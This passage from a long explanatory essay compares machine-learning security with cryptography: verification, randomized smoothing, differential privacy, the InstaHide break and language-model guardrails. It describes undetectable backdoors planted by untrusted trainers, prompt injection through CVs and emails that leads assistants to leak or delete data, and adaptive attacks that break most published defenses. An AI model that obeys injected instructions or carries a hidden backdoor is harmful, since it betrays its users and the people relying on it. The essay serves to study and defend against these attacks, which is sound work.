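over all the variables. For x between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends. A verifier that could always tell whether some input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0 could solve 3-SAT. In the other direction, anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, which is what places the problem in the class NP.

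A hard problem protects a cipher because the attacker has to solve it. In neural network verification, the defender has to solve the hard problem, because she must rule out every counterexample while the attacker needs only one. Gradient ascent usually finds one quickly in an ordinary network. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a verifier may succeed on many networks used in practice.

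### How large a network can verifiers handle?

An annual competition measures what verifiers can do in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that eleven submitted tools. The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 percent), proving the condition in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

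These are good results for problems of this size. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), but only 18 of the problems involved it, and some of those allowed changes to just one pixel. Other networks with more than 60 million parameters took only two to five inputs. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, while language models commonly have billions. Their designers had reduced the number of layers in these vision transformers to make verification feasible, and the networks classified only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly.

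Networks become easier to verify if their designers train them for it. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six such networks to the competition and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. These are the results for the four CIFAR-10 networks:

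| Largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 levels | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 levels | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The verifier's results at 2 levels don't establish whether the wide network or the standard one is more robust, because the wide network is harder to check. The wide network looks less robust, but if every undecided image turned out to be safe, its score would be 74.6 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the standard network.

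Unlike a score against PGD, certified accuracy is a lower bound that no future attack within the limit can reduce, provided the verifier is correct. Verifiers can make mistakes. One tool in the competition gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round numbers, which can matter when an output is very close to the boundary. The organizers hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check.

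Each certificate also covers only one image and its near neighbors. A bank can rely on the counter-mode theorem for future messages, but a classifier's owner must run the verifier again for every new image. Another approach, randomized smoothing, gives guarantees without analyzing the network's internals.

### No hard problem and no key

Cryptographers cannot prove that factoring is hard either, so they isolate that claim as an assumption. Judson and Feigenbaum contrast separable assumptions, such as decisional Diffie-Hellman, with modeling assumptions, which people can judge only in the setting where they apply. Machine learning relies heavily on modeling assumptions, for example that a hospital has collected enough data and that its future patients will resemble its past ones. An attacker deliberately violates the second assumption by choosing inputs unlike the training examples.

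Assuming that nobody can efficiently find an adversarial image for a particular network only restates the claim that the network is secure. The assumption would also apply to just one set of weights, so outsiders would have to examine a new one whenever the designer retrained the network. A useful reduction would show that anyone who finds an adversarial image can also solve some problem that mathematicians have studied for its own sake. No such problem has gained acceptance as a basis for the security of ordinary image classifiers.

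Machine-learning defenses also often lack a secret key. A bank can decrypt a message that a thief can't read because only the bank has the key. A public image classifier has to give correct answers to strangers who share no secret with its owner, and an attacker can submit images just as they do. Hiding the weights or adding random choices does not create a lasting secret, as the earlier attacks showed. The owner also has no equivalent of key length. A larger network or longer training may improve robustness, but no known setting doubles the attacker's work each time the owner raises it by one.

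Neural networks must also be useful, which makes the problem harder. A cipher works if its output looks random to everyone without the key, whereas a classifier has to respond to a small change that turns a 3 into an 8 and ignore an equally small change that doesn't. In Kaulen's experiment, the standard network trained to resist changes of 8 levels classified 57 percent of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 95 percent for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Language models face the same conflict between safety and usefulness, since refusing every request would make a model perfectly safe but useless.

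Papernot relates this to an old rule of computer security, that a protective mechanism should be small and simple. A web server, for example, can pass its traffic through a short, well-studied encryption program. In machine learning, many weaknesses come from the training method, so a designer often cannot fix them without changing how the whole model learns.

### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

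One strong theorem about machine-learning models rests on cryptographic assumptions, but it helps the attacker. Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest firm could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answers. The firm could then sell applicants a small change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The bank would want to test the model for a backdoor before using it.

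In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that such tests can fail under two threat models. In the first, the bank can submit any applications it likes and see the answers but does not look inside the model. The firm can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that any efficient test has only a negligible probability of finding an application on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. This is a weak assumption, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains, because cryptographers can build signatures from any function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

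In the second threat model, the bank sees all the weights and the training data, and the firm must use the training method the bank has chosen. The firm controls only the random numbers that the method uses. Even so, Goldwasser and colleagues proved for two simple kinds of model, each with a single hidden layer, that no efficient test can tell a model with a backdoor from one without. One kind is a random Fourier feature network, whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, and the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. The other is a random ReLU network, for which the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in random data.

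The theorem also limits what anyone can certify. Imagine a training method that always produces perfectly robust networks, and suppose an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for it. In the backdoored network, every input has an adversarial example. Now let C be an efficient program that certifies networks and never certifies one that is not robust. It must reject the backdoored network, so

Pr[C accepts a backdoored network] = 0

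If C accepted honest networks more than a negligible fraction of the time, it would tell the two apart, which no test can do. C must therefore also reject almost every honest network, even though all of them are robust.

This backdoor result is consistent with the verification results. If an efficient verifier can certify most of the networks that a training method produces, the same argument shows that nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor of this kind in them. But the backdoor result does mean that a client who receives a network from an untrusted trainer cannot, in general, establish by efficient testing that it is safe. Nobody has yet proved the stronger result for modern deep networks, whose training changes the weights in every layer and might erase anything hidden in the random starting values.

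A client may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser's co-author Or Zamir compares this to using hand sanitizer without knowing whether your hands are dirty. But the remedies that Goldwasser and colleagues consider all have limits. The trainer could prove that it followed the agreed method with properly random numbers, but this takes far more computation and would not help a bank that also relies on the trainer to choose the method. The bank could train the model a little further itself, but backdoors based on signatures can survive this. It could also add random noise to each application, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs.

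### Is machine-learning security merely young?

Researchers who compare machine-learning security with early cryptography disagree about which period it resembles. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, an essay on his website, Schneier compares it to the 1990s, when cryptographers broke new ciphers soon after publication, as researchers now break defenses for machine-learning models. Cryptography settled down once people better understood attack and defense, and he expects machine learning to do the same, although he calls it "a sloppy misunderstood mess" that is currently nowhere near as mathematically sound as cryptography. He also expects most attackers to bypass the mathematics. For example, an intruder who can break into an image-recognition system and swap the labels "gun" and "turtle" does not need adversarial examples.

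Vinod Vaikuntanathan, another author of the backdoor theorem, told Quanta Magazine that research on such weaknesses reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built working systems without a general theory to explain them. Carlini compares the field to an even earlier period, writing in his slides, "We are crypto pre-Shannon". Just before that, he shows a photograph with two altered versions that are equally far from the original by a standard measure of pixel distance. His point seems to be that the measure does not match what people see, so researchers do not yet have the right definition. He adds that networks also make mistakes on natural changes in photographs, with no attacker involved.

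The choice of decade matters because cryptographers in the 1990s already knew what they were trying to achieve. Goldwasser and two colleagues had published the first signature scheme with a rigorous security proof in 1988, and the counter-mode proof followed in 1997. When someone broke a cipher, everyone could agree on what it had failed to do. Schneier's comparison therefore best fits the narrow problem of small pixel changes, which has an exact definition and improving verifiers, although Rando and colleagues still describe it as largely unsolved after a decade. Carlini's comparison is more accurate for harmful answers from language models, because that problem lacks a definition.

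Carlini also told The Cognitive Revolution that designers might repeatedly attack and repair a model for decades, as cryptographers did before they arrived at AES, and end up with something robust that nobody can fully explain. He would accept such a defense if the alternative were nothing, but he would worry that someone might break it later. He also doubts the comparison with cryptography, because designers must keep a model useful as well as secure, and its components are much harder to analyze than a cipher's. He warns that any two fields probably have more differences than similarities.

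Frequent changes to models also make it harder to accumulate evidence of security. AES has stayed the same since 2001, so each failed attack adds to the evidence that the cipher people use today is secure. Many leading language models are closed to outsiders, and Rando and colleagues note that companies update them without announcing it. A researcher who finds that an attack no longer works may not know whether the company fixed the weakness, blocked that one prompt or replaced the model. Rando and colleagues recommend that scientists work on smaller problems with formal definitions, where a failed attack on a fixed target would count as evidence.

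## Randomized smoothing and differential privacy

A verifier has to analyze a network's weights, which limits it to fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing and differential privacy avoid this problem by adding random noise. In randomized smoothing, the owner adds noise to an image before the network classifies it, and can prove that small changes to the image do not alter the label. In differential privacy, the owner adds noise during training, and can prove that the finished model reveals only a limited amount about any one training example. Both proofs depend on the mathematical properties of the noise, so they hold for any network.

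### Voting over noisy copies

To smooth a classifier, the owner makes many copies of an image, adds fresh noise to each, has the network label every copy, and reports the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, so each brightness value changes by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. These random changes are much larger than the attacker's and obscure them.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection this gives. They measure the total size of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could move one pixel by the full 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability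 that it gets the runner-up. The reported label stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ works backwards from the probability to z. Ninety percent of draws fall below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the network labels 90 percent of the copies "dog" and 10 percent "truck", then

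R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

### Why the radius holds

Suppose the attacker adds a change δ of size r to the image x. The cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ but still overlaps the old cloud, so many points in the new cloud could also have come from the old one. The network mostly answered "dog" on the old cloud, so its answers cannot all have changed.

To find the worst case, compare how likely a particular noisy image z is in the new cloud and in the old one. The ratio is

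exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) )

where δ·(z − x) measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attacker's change. The ratio depends on nothing else about z. The worst possible network still has to label 90 percent of the old cloud "dog", but it can choose the points that become rarest after the move. These are all the points on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics about telling two distributions apart.

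For 90 percent of the old cloud to lie on the "dog" side, the boundary must be 1.28σ from the center. Moving the cloud by r brings its center that much closer, so even the worst network gives

Pr["dog" after the change] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.3, the bound is Φ(0.68), or about 75 percent. It falls to one half at r = 0.64, the radius given by the formula. With more than two labels, a similar bound limits how much the runner-up's probability can rise, and R is halfway between the two boundaries.

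The formula cannot be improved without more information about the network. Cohen and colleagues showed that, for any change larger than R, some network with the same vote shares would give a different answer.

Attackers defeated random resizing in 2018 by averaging the gradient over many random draws. This does not help against smoothing, because the theorem already applies to the average over all possible noise. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network, σ and the whole procedure. Carlini lists certified defenses of this kind, along with adversarial training, as exceptions to his rule that attackers break everything.

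### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the owner has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate its share. From that they calculated a lower bound on p_A with at most a 0.1 percent chance of being too high, and they set p_B to one minus that bound. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being false because of an unlucky sample.

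Sampling also limits the radius. Suppose all n copies get the label "dog". If the true probability of "dog" is p, the chance of such a result is pⁿ. The lower bound for a failure probability α is the p that makes this chance equal to α:

p_A ≥ α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. This limit applies even to a network that labels every image "dog", whose true radius is infinite. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

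Certifying one image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds on the graphics processor that Cohen and colleagues used. At that rate, certifying the collection's 50,000 test images would take over 1,500 hours, a figure that *RRISE* (2026) also gives. Labeling an image without calculating its radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program returned no label for 12 percent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than R, which cannot alter the winning label but can make the vote so close that the program often returns no label.

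### Progress on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues' 2019 smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49 percent at radius 0.5. They trained their network on noisy images because ordinary networks recognize them poorly. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image, so they had to choose between certifying small changes for many images and large changes for fewer.

Much of the later improvement came from removing the noise before classification. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) passed each noisy copy through a publicly available diffusion model, a type of network that learns to remove noise and is common in image generators. They then ran the result through an ordinary classifier, and trained neither network themselves. The theorem still applies because the two networks together count as a single classifier.

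Denoising sometimes changes what the picture shows. *DensePure* (2022) reduced the damage by cleaning each noisy copy 40 times, with different random choices, and taking a vote. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, instead searched for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and trained the classifier on the results. Their certified accuracies on ImageNet compare as follows:

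| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | *DensePure*, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 77.8% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 67.0% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 25.8% | 29% |

The differences between the last two columns may be due to chance, since Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images. They also used a smaller classifier than *DensePure* did. The repeated cleaning is slow. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports that even a reduced version with five votes took 52 minutes per image. The paper's method, which trains one network to both clean and classify images, took 1 minute 41 seconds and certified 64 percent of images at radius 0.5.

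Researchers are also trying to reduce the sampling that certification requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster by propagating the noise through a linear approximation of the network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that take less computation but have "marginal" guarantees, which hold on average over images instead of for each one. These guarantees are weaker for security because an attacker can look for images on which the certificate is wrong.

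A designer can also get a guarantee without noise by building a network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. A small change to the image can then have only a small effect on the scores. If the sign of a single score decides between two labels, a score of 0.8 certifies a radius of 0.8. This requires no sampling, so there is no risk that an unlucky sample produces a wrong certificate. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built such networks with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this kind. The guarantee depends on the network's design, so it is not available for a network already trained in the usual way.

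### What a certificate leaves out

A radius of 0.5 is small for an ImageNet photograph. The image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colors each, or 150,528 brightness values. Changing every value by a single level out of 255 gives a total change of

√150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52

which is already three times the radius. The usual limit of 8 levels per pixel allows a total change of about 12. The 77.8 percent in the table therefore does not mean that the classifier would withstand the attacks that broke earlier defenses. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of about 2 levels to every value, and covering 8 levels would take a radius of 1.74.

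Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, because a viewer or a network can average neighboring pixels. This should allow a larger σ and a larger radius. But a certificate would still not cover changes that exceed the radius yet don't matter to a person, such as shifting the whole picture slightly to one side.

A certificate also does not show that the label is correct. If the network labels 99 percent of the noisy copies of a dog photograph "truck", the owner can certify "truck" with a large radius. Researchers can exclude such cases from the certified accuracy because they know the true labels of their test images, but someone classifying a new photograph usually has no true label to check against.

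The user may not know whether a photograph has been altered. Suppose the one she receives has a certified radius of 0.64. If an attacker changed it by less than that, the original lies within the radius and would have received the same label. She can conclude that such an attack did not change the label, but not that the label is correct.

### The definition of differential privacy

Randomized smoothing grew out of research on privacy. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues used inequalities from differential privacy to prove an early guarantee for it, treating a change to an image like a change to a database. Their bound was loose, and their certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was only 16 percent.

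Differential privacy itself deals with what a model reveals about its training data. Language models can memorize passages from that data, and an attacker can sometimes get a model to repeat them. Removing names and phone numbers beforehand helps, but nobody can list everything that might be sensitive. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a definition in 2006 that avoids the need for a list. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one example is missing from D′. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

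Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. This ε has nothing to do with the limit on pixel changes. It controls how much more likely any outcome can become because of one example, while δ allows a small additional probability that the first term does not cover.

The definition resembles the left-or-right game for encryption. A challenger flips a coin to decide whether to train a model on D or D′, and an attacker who knows both datasets inspects the model and guesses which one was used. When δ is small enough to ignore, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The table gives this limit and the corresponding advantage on Bellare and Rogaway's scale. The last column is for an attacker who initially thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a certain patient's record is in the data, and gives the highest probability she could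 assign to this after inspecting the model.

| ε | Largest likelihood ratio, e^ε | Best chance of a correct guess | Advantage | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.46 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.76 | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 97% |

The attacker remains unsure at ε = 1, but at ε = 8 she could become almost certain without violating the guarantee. These are upper limits on what she can learn, and a particular model may reveal much less.

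Differential privacy doesn't hide facts that many examples share. A model can still learn that a disease is common among smokers, and this may reveal something about a smoker whose record was never in the data. Differential privacy also doesn't hide the data from the company that trains the model, which sees every record.

### Training with noise

The usual way to meet the definition is to change how training updates the weights. In ordinary training, the computer averages the gradients of a batch of examples, and one unusual example with a very large gradient can have a strong effect on the result. The private version, which Martín Abadi and colleagues described in 2016, adds four steps:

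1. Choose each batch at random, including every example with the same small probability.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example and shorten any that is longer than a fixed limit C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add the shortened gradients together, add Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and use the result to update the weights.
4. Keep a running total of the privacy lost in all the updates, and stop before it exceeds the chosen ε and δ.

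The shortening in step 2, called clipping, ensures that one example can move the sum by at most C, for any network and any example. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether the sum includes that example. As in smoothing, the proof compares two overlapping bell curves whose centers are a known distance apart. The proof also covers any later use of the finished model, including publishing its weights.

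Random batches help because an attacker does not know which updates used a given example. Large batches also help, since the noise needed to hide one example stays the same as the batch grows and so matters less relative to the combined gradients of the other examples.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025), a technical paper from Google, describes a one-billion-parameter language model that the company trained with differential privacy from the start. Google called it the largest such model with publicly available weights. Its privacy guarantee has ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Some developers apply differential privacy only when they adapt an existing model to new data. This does not protect the much larger body of text used in the original training, which the model may already have memorized.

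The training used 100,000 updates with about 518,000 examples in each. The data contained 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each sequence therefore appeared, on average, in about four of the 100,000 updates. This is why fairly little noise in each update could give an overall ε of 2.

The guarantee protects one of these sequences, not a whole document or person. A long document may fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, in which case each copy counts separately. As a general rule, ε is multiplied by the number of sequences involved, so someone whose private details appear in four of them has a weaker guarantee, with ε = 8 and a larger δ.

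The value of δ is also less reassuring than it looks. A program that published each sequence with probability 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would satisfy the definition, yet it would publish 1.4 of the 12.7 billion sequences on average. For this reason, researchers usually want δ to be much smaller than 1 divided by the number of examples. Noisy training does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, because the privacy loss from Gaussian noise grows gradually, but ε and δ alone do not guarantee this.

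The Google team compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without private training, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

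The team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also used an older design and older training data. The large difference on trivia is expected, however, because a fact that appears in only a few sequences is hard to distinguish from a private detail.

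The team also tested for memorization by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checking whether it produced the next 50. The model produced no copies or near copies, although every earlier Gemma model had produced some. This result is more encouraging than the guarantee, which at ε = 2 allows an attacker an advantage of 0.76. But the test covers only one method of attack, and a better one might extract training data.

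### InstaHide

Since private training makes models less accurate, researchers have looked for ways to protect data with less loss of accuracy. InstaHide, a method from 2020 that won a Bell Labs Prize, was meant for situations like that of a hospital that wants an outside company to train a classifier on its X-rays without seeing them. Its designers presented it as a kind of encryption. The hospital blends each private image with several others, some of which may come from a public collection. It then flips the sign of each pixel value at random, so 0.22 might become −0.22. The company trains an ordinary network on the blended images.

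Carlini, Deng and colleagues broke InstaHide within the year in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020). InstaHide's designers had published a challenge with 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones, so each private image had been used about 50 times. The attackers removed the effect of the sign flips by taking absolute values. They then trained a neural network to recognize when two encoded images contained the same private image, and used it to group the images. Within each group, the private image stayed the same while the images blended with it varied, so the attackers could treat the other images as noise and solve a set of equations for the private one.

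The attack on InstaHide recovered all 100 private images almost exactly. Blending in more images made the attack stronger. An attacker who knows the public images can usually recover a private image from a single encoding. The attackers also found a weakness in the software's random-number generator, which let them obtain the original images and check their results.

InstaHide had no proof that its encodings met a precise definition of privacy. Its random choices left a pattern that connected different encodings of the same image, which let a network sort the encodings into groups. That was enough to fail the left-or-right game, even before anyone reconstructed a picture. In counter mode, by contrast, finding such a pattern would mean finding a weakness in AES.

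### Why the numbers are weaker than in cryptography

Randomized smoothing and differential privacy have an advantage over AES because they need no hardness assumption. Their guarantees hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, provided the noise is truly random and the software has no mistakes. However, the amount of protection they guarantee is limited.

In smoothing, the chance of a false certificate can be made as small as failure probabilities in cryptography, so it behaves much like a security parameter. If the owner lowers it from 0.001 to 2⁻¹²⁸ and still takes 100,000 samples, the largest possible radius falls only from 3.8σ to about 3.1σ. The radius can't be scaled as freely, because a larger σ eventually hides the picture. The distance between images also limits it. If a photograph of a dog and one of a truck are a distance of 10 apart, their certified radii cannot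 add up to more than 10, or some image between them would need both labels.

Differential privacy has a similar limit. Removing one example from a dataset can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all n examples one at a time can change it by a factor of at most e^(nε), ignoring δ. If ε were much smaller than 1/n, this factor would be close to 1, and training on all the data would give almost the same model as training on none. For VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences, 1/n is about 2⁻³⁴, so no useful model could have an ε near 2⁻¹²⁸.

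Carlini and colleagues proved a related result for any method that encodes a dataset before training. If the resulting model is at least 51 percent accurate, an attacker can distinguish the encodings of two datasets that differ in one example, with an advantage of roughly 1/n or more. The encoded data must be useful to people without a key, so it cannot look completely random to an attacker.

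## Guardrails for language models and limits placed around them

Randomized smoothing and differential privacy can offer guarantees because their designers could state exactly what they protect against: an alteration of a certain size, or the presence of one training example. Nobody has a similar measure for text. Users can send a language model anything, and a harmful request may not resemble the ones its developers anticipated. Most developers therefore rely on guardrails, a loose term for the training, written rules and filters meant to keep a model from giving forbidden answers or taking unauthorized actions.

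In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get an answer that the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for building a weapon. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model treats it as an instruction. The user is usually the victim. For example, an assistant with access to the user's mailbox might forward private messages or delete files because a stranger sent an email asking it to.

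### Why databases can separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that query a database in a language called SQL. Suppose a library lets visitors search its catalogue by author, and a programmer builds each query by pasting the visitor's text into a SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and may be able to copy or change every record. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterized query, which sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The command is already fixed when the text arrives, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as an author's name to search for.

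In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C says that language models have no equivalent remedy. In his example, a recruiter's program gives a model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV. The model receives both as a single sequence of tokens and only predicts the next token from the ones before it. This process gives the recruiter's instruction no special authority, so a candidate can hide a line in the CV that the model follows.

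Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, or put markers around outside text. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but points out that they impose a distinction between instructions and other text on a technology that doesn't have one. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. He advises assuming that this will sometimes happen and limiting the damage. If an organization cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be unsuitable for the job.

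This argument applies to how present models work and doesn't prove that no model could learn to distinguish instructions from data. A human recruiter reads her instructions and a CV with the same eyes and rarely confuses them. But a learned habit of ignoring instructions in data is a heuristic defense, and an attacker can search for cases where it fails.

### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

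Designers of guardrails have usually tested them on a fixed list of old attacks, a mistake that image-classifier researchers had largely stopped making by 2020. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12, although most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

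Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are defenses against prompt injection. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on the request. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defense succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Participants in an online contest found another 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The best attack on RPO, which adds protective text tuned to stop known jailbreaks, succeeded 98 percent of the time. The percentages for different defenses are not strictly comparable because the researchers followed each designer's own test where they could.

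Attacking a language model takes more human effort than attacking an image classifier. Gradient ascent finds adversarial images better than any person can, but words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts, and small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable for this reason, while human contestants succeeded in every scenario they faced. A designer therefore can't rely on one standard attack program to test a new guardrail.

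The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power, as cryptographers do. They accept that a defense can be secure solely because breaking it takes too much computation, but they distinguish the hardness of a cipher from an attack that needs a few days on graphics processors. They would not consider a defense computationally secure if a cluster of processors could break it in 24 hours. A guardrail also has no equivalent of key length that its designer could increase to offset an attacker's faster hardware.

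A buyer might still want a guardrail that turns an effortless attack into one that takes a day on a cluster, but the study did not try to measure how much effort attacks take. A later paper, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea for web agents, AI systems that click and type on websites for a user. Attacks on the defenses it tested took little effort. The attacker had at most ten rounds of feedback per page and no access to the defense's weights, yet the attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average, both against 10 defense configurations for agents that see only screenshots and against 11 for agents that also read the page's code. Success meant that the agent had completed the harmful action, such as downloading a file.

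### Checking replies with ordinary code

One kind of defense has a better record. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, built a chatbot whose hidden instructions contained three secrets, including a login token. Another AI system played a user who wanted them. It made ten attempts per round and learned from the replies. A program scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the hidden text appeared in it, and a score of 0.9 counted as a critical leak. The nine configurations fared as follows:

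| Configuration | What it does | First critical leak |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | Nothing | Round 9 |
| Input screening | Blocks suspicious messages, using a list of patterns and a second model | Round 39 |
| Security rules | Tells the model never to reveal secrets | Round 49 |
| Delimiters | Marks the user's text as data | Round 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy | Ranks the developer's instructions above the user's | Round 247 |
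| Sandwich | Puts security rules before and after the other instructions | Round 277 |
| Everything except the output check | Combines all the other defenses | None in 500 rounds |
| Output check | Blocks replies that repeat hidden text | None in 500 rounds |
| Everything | Combines all the defenses | None in 500 rounds |

The length of the test greatly affected how secure a defense appeared. After 25 rounds, the sandwich defense had leaked in only 0.4 percent of attempts, and only a fragment of its instructions. A designer who stopped testing there would have thought it nearly secure. Most defenses leaked little for a long time and then nearly everything in a single round, so small leaks did not show how close the attacker was to succeeding.

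The output check is ordinary code that compares each reply with the hidden instructions before the user sees it. An attacker can persuade the model to reveal a secret, but she cannot persuade the check to let it through, because the check does not interpret language. It also has an easier job than input screening. Attackers can phrase a request in endless ways, whereas the check has only a short list of strings to look for. Deep and colleagues ran the two configurations that included it three times each and reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Their description of six runs with 5,000 attacks each would make 30,000.)

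No leaks in 15,000 attempts does not mean that the leak rate is zero. If each attempt succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leak would be

(1 − p)¹⁵'⁰⁰⁰

The chance that a system passes the test falls to 5 percent when its leak rate p is about 3/15,000, or 1 in 5,000. The test can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only leak rates above 1 in 5,000. At that rate, an attacker who made a million attempts would succeed about 200 times. Counting 30,000 attacks instead improves the bound only to 1 in 10,000. Showing by testing alone that a rate is below 2⁻¹²⁸ would take about 10³⁹ attempts.

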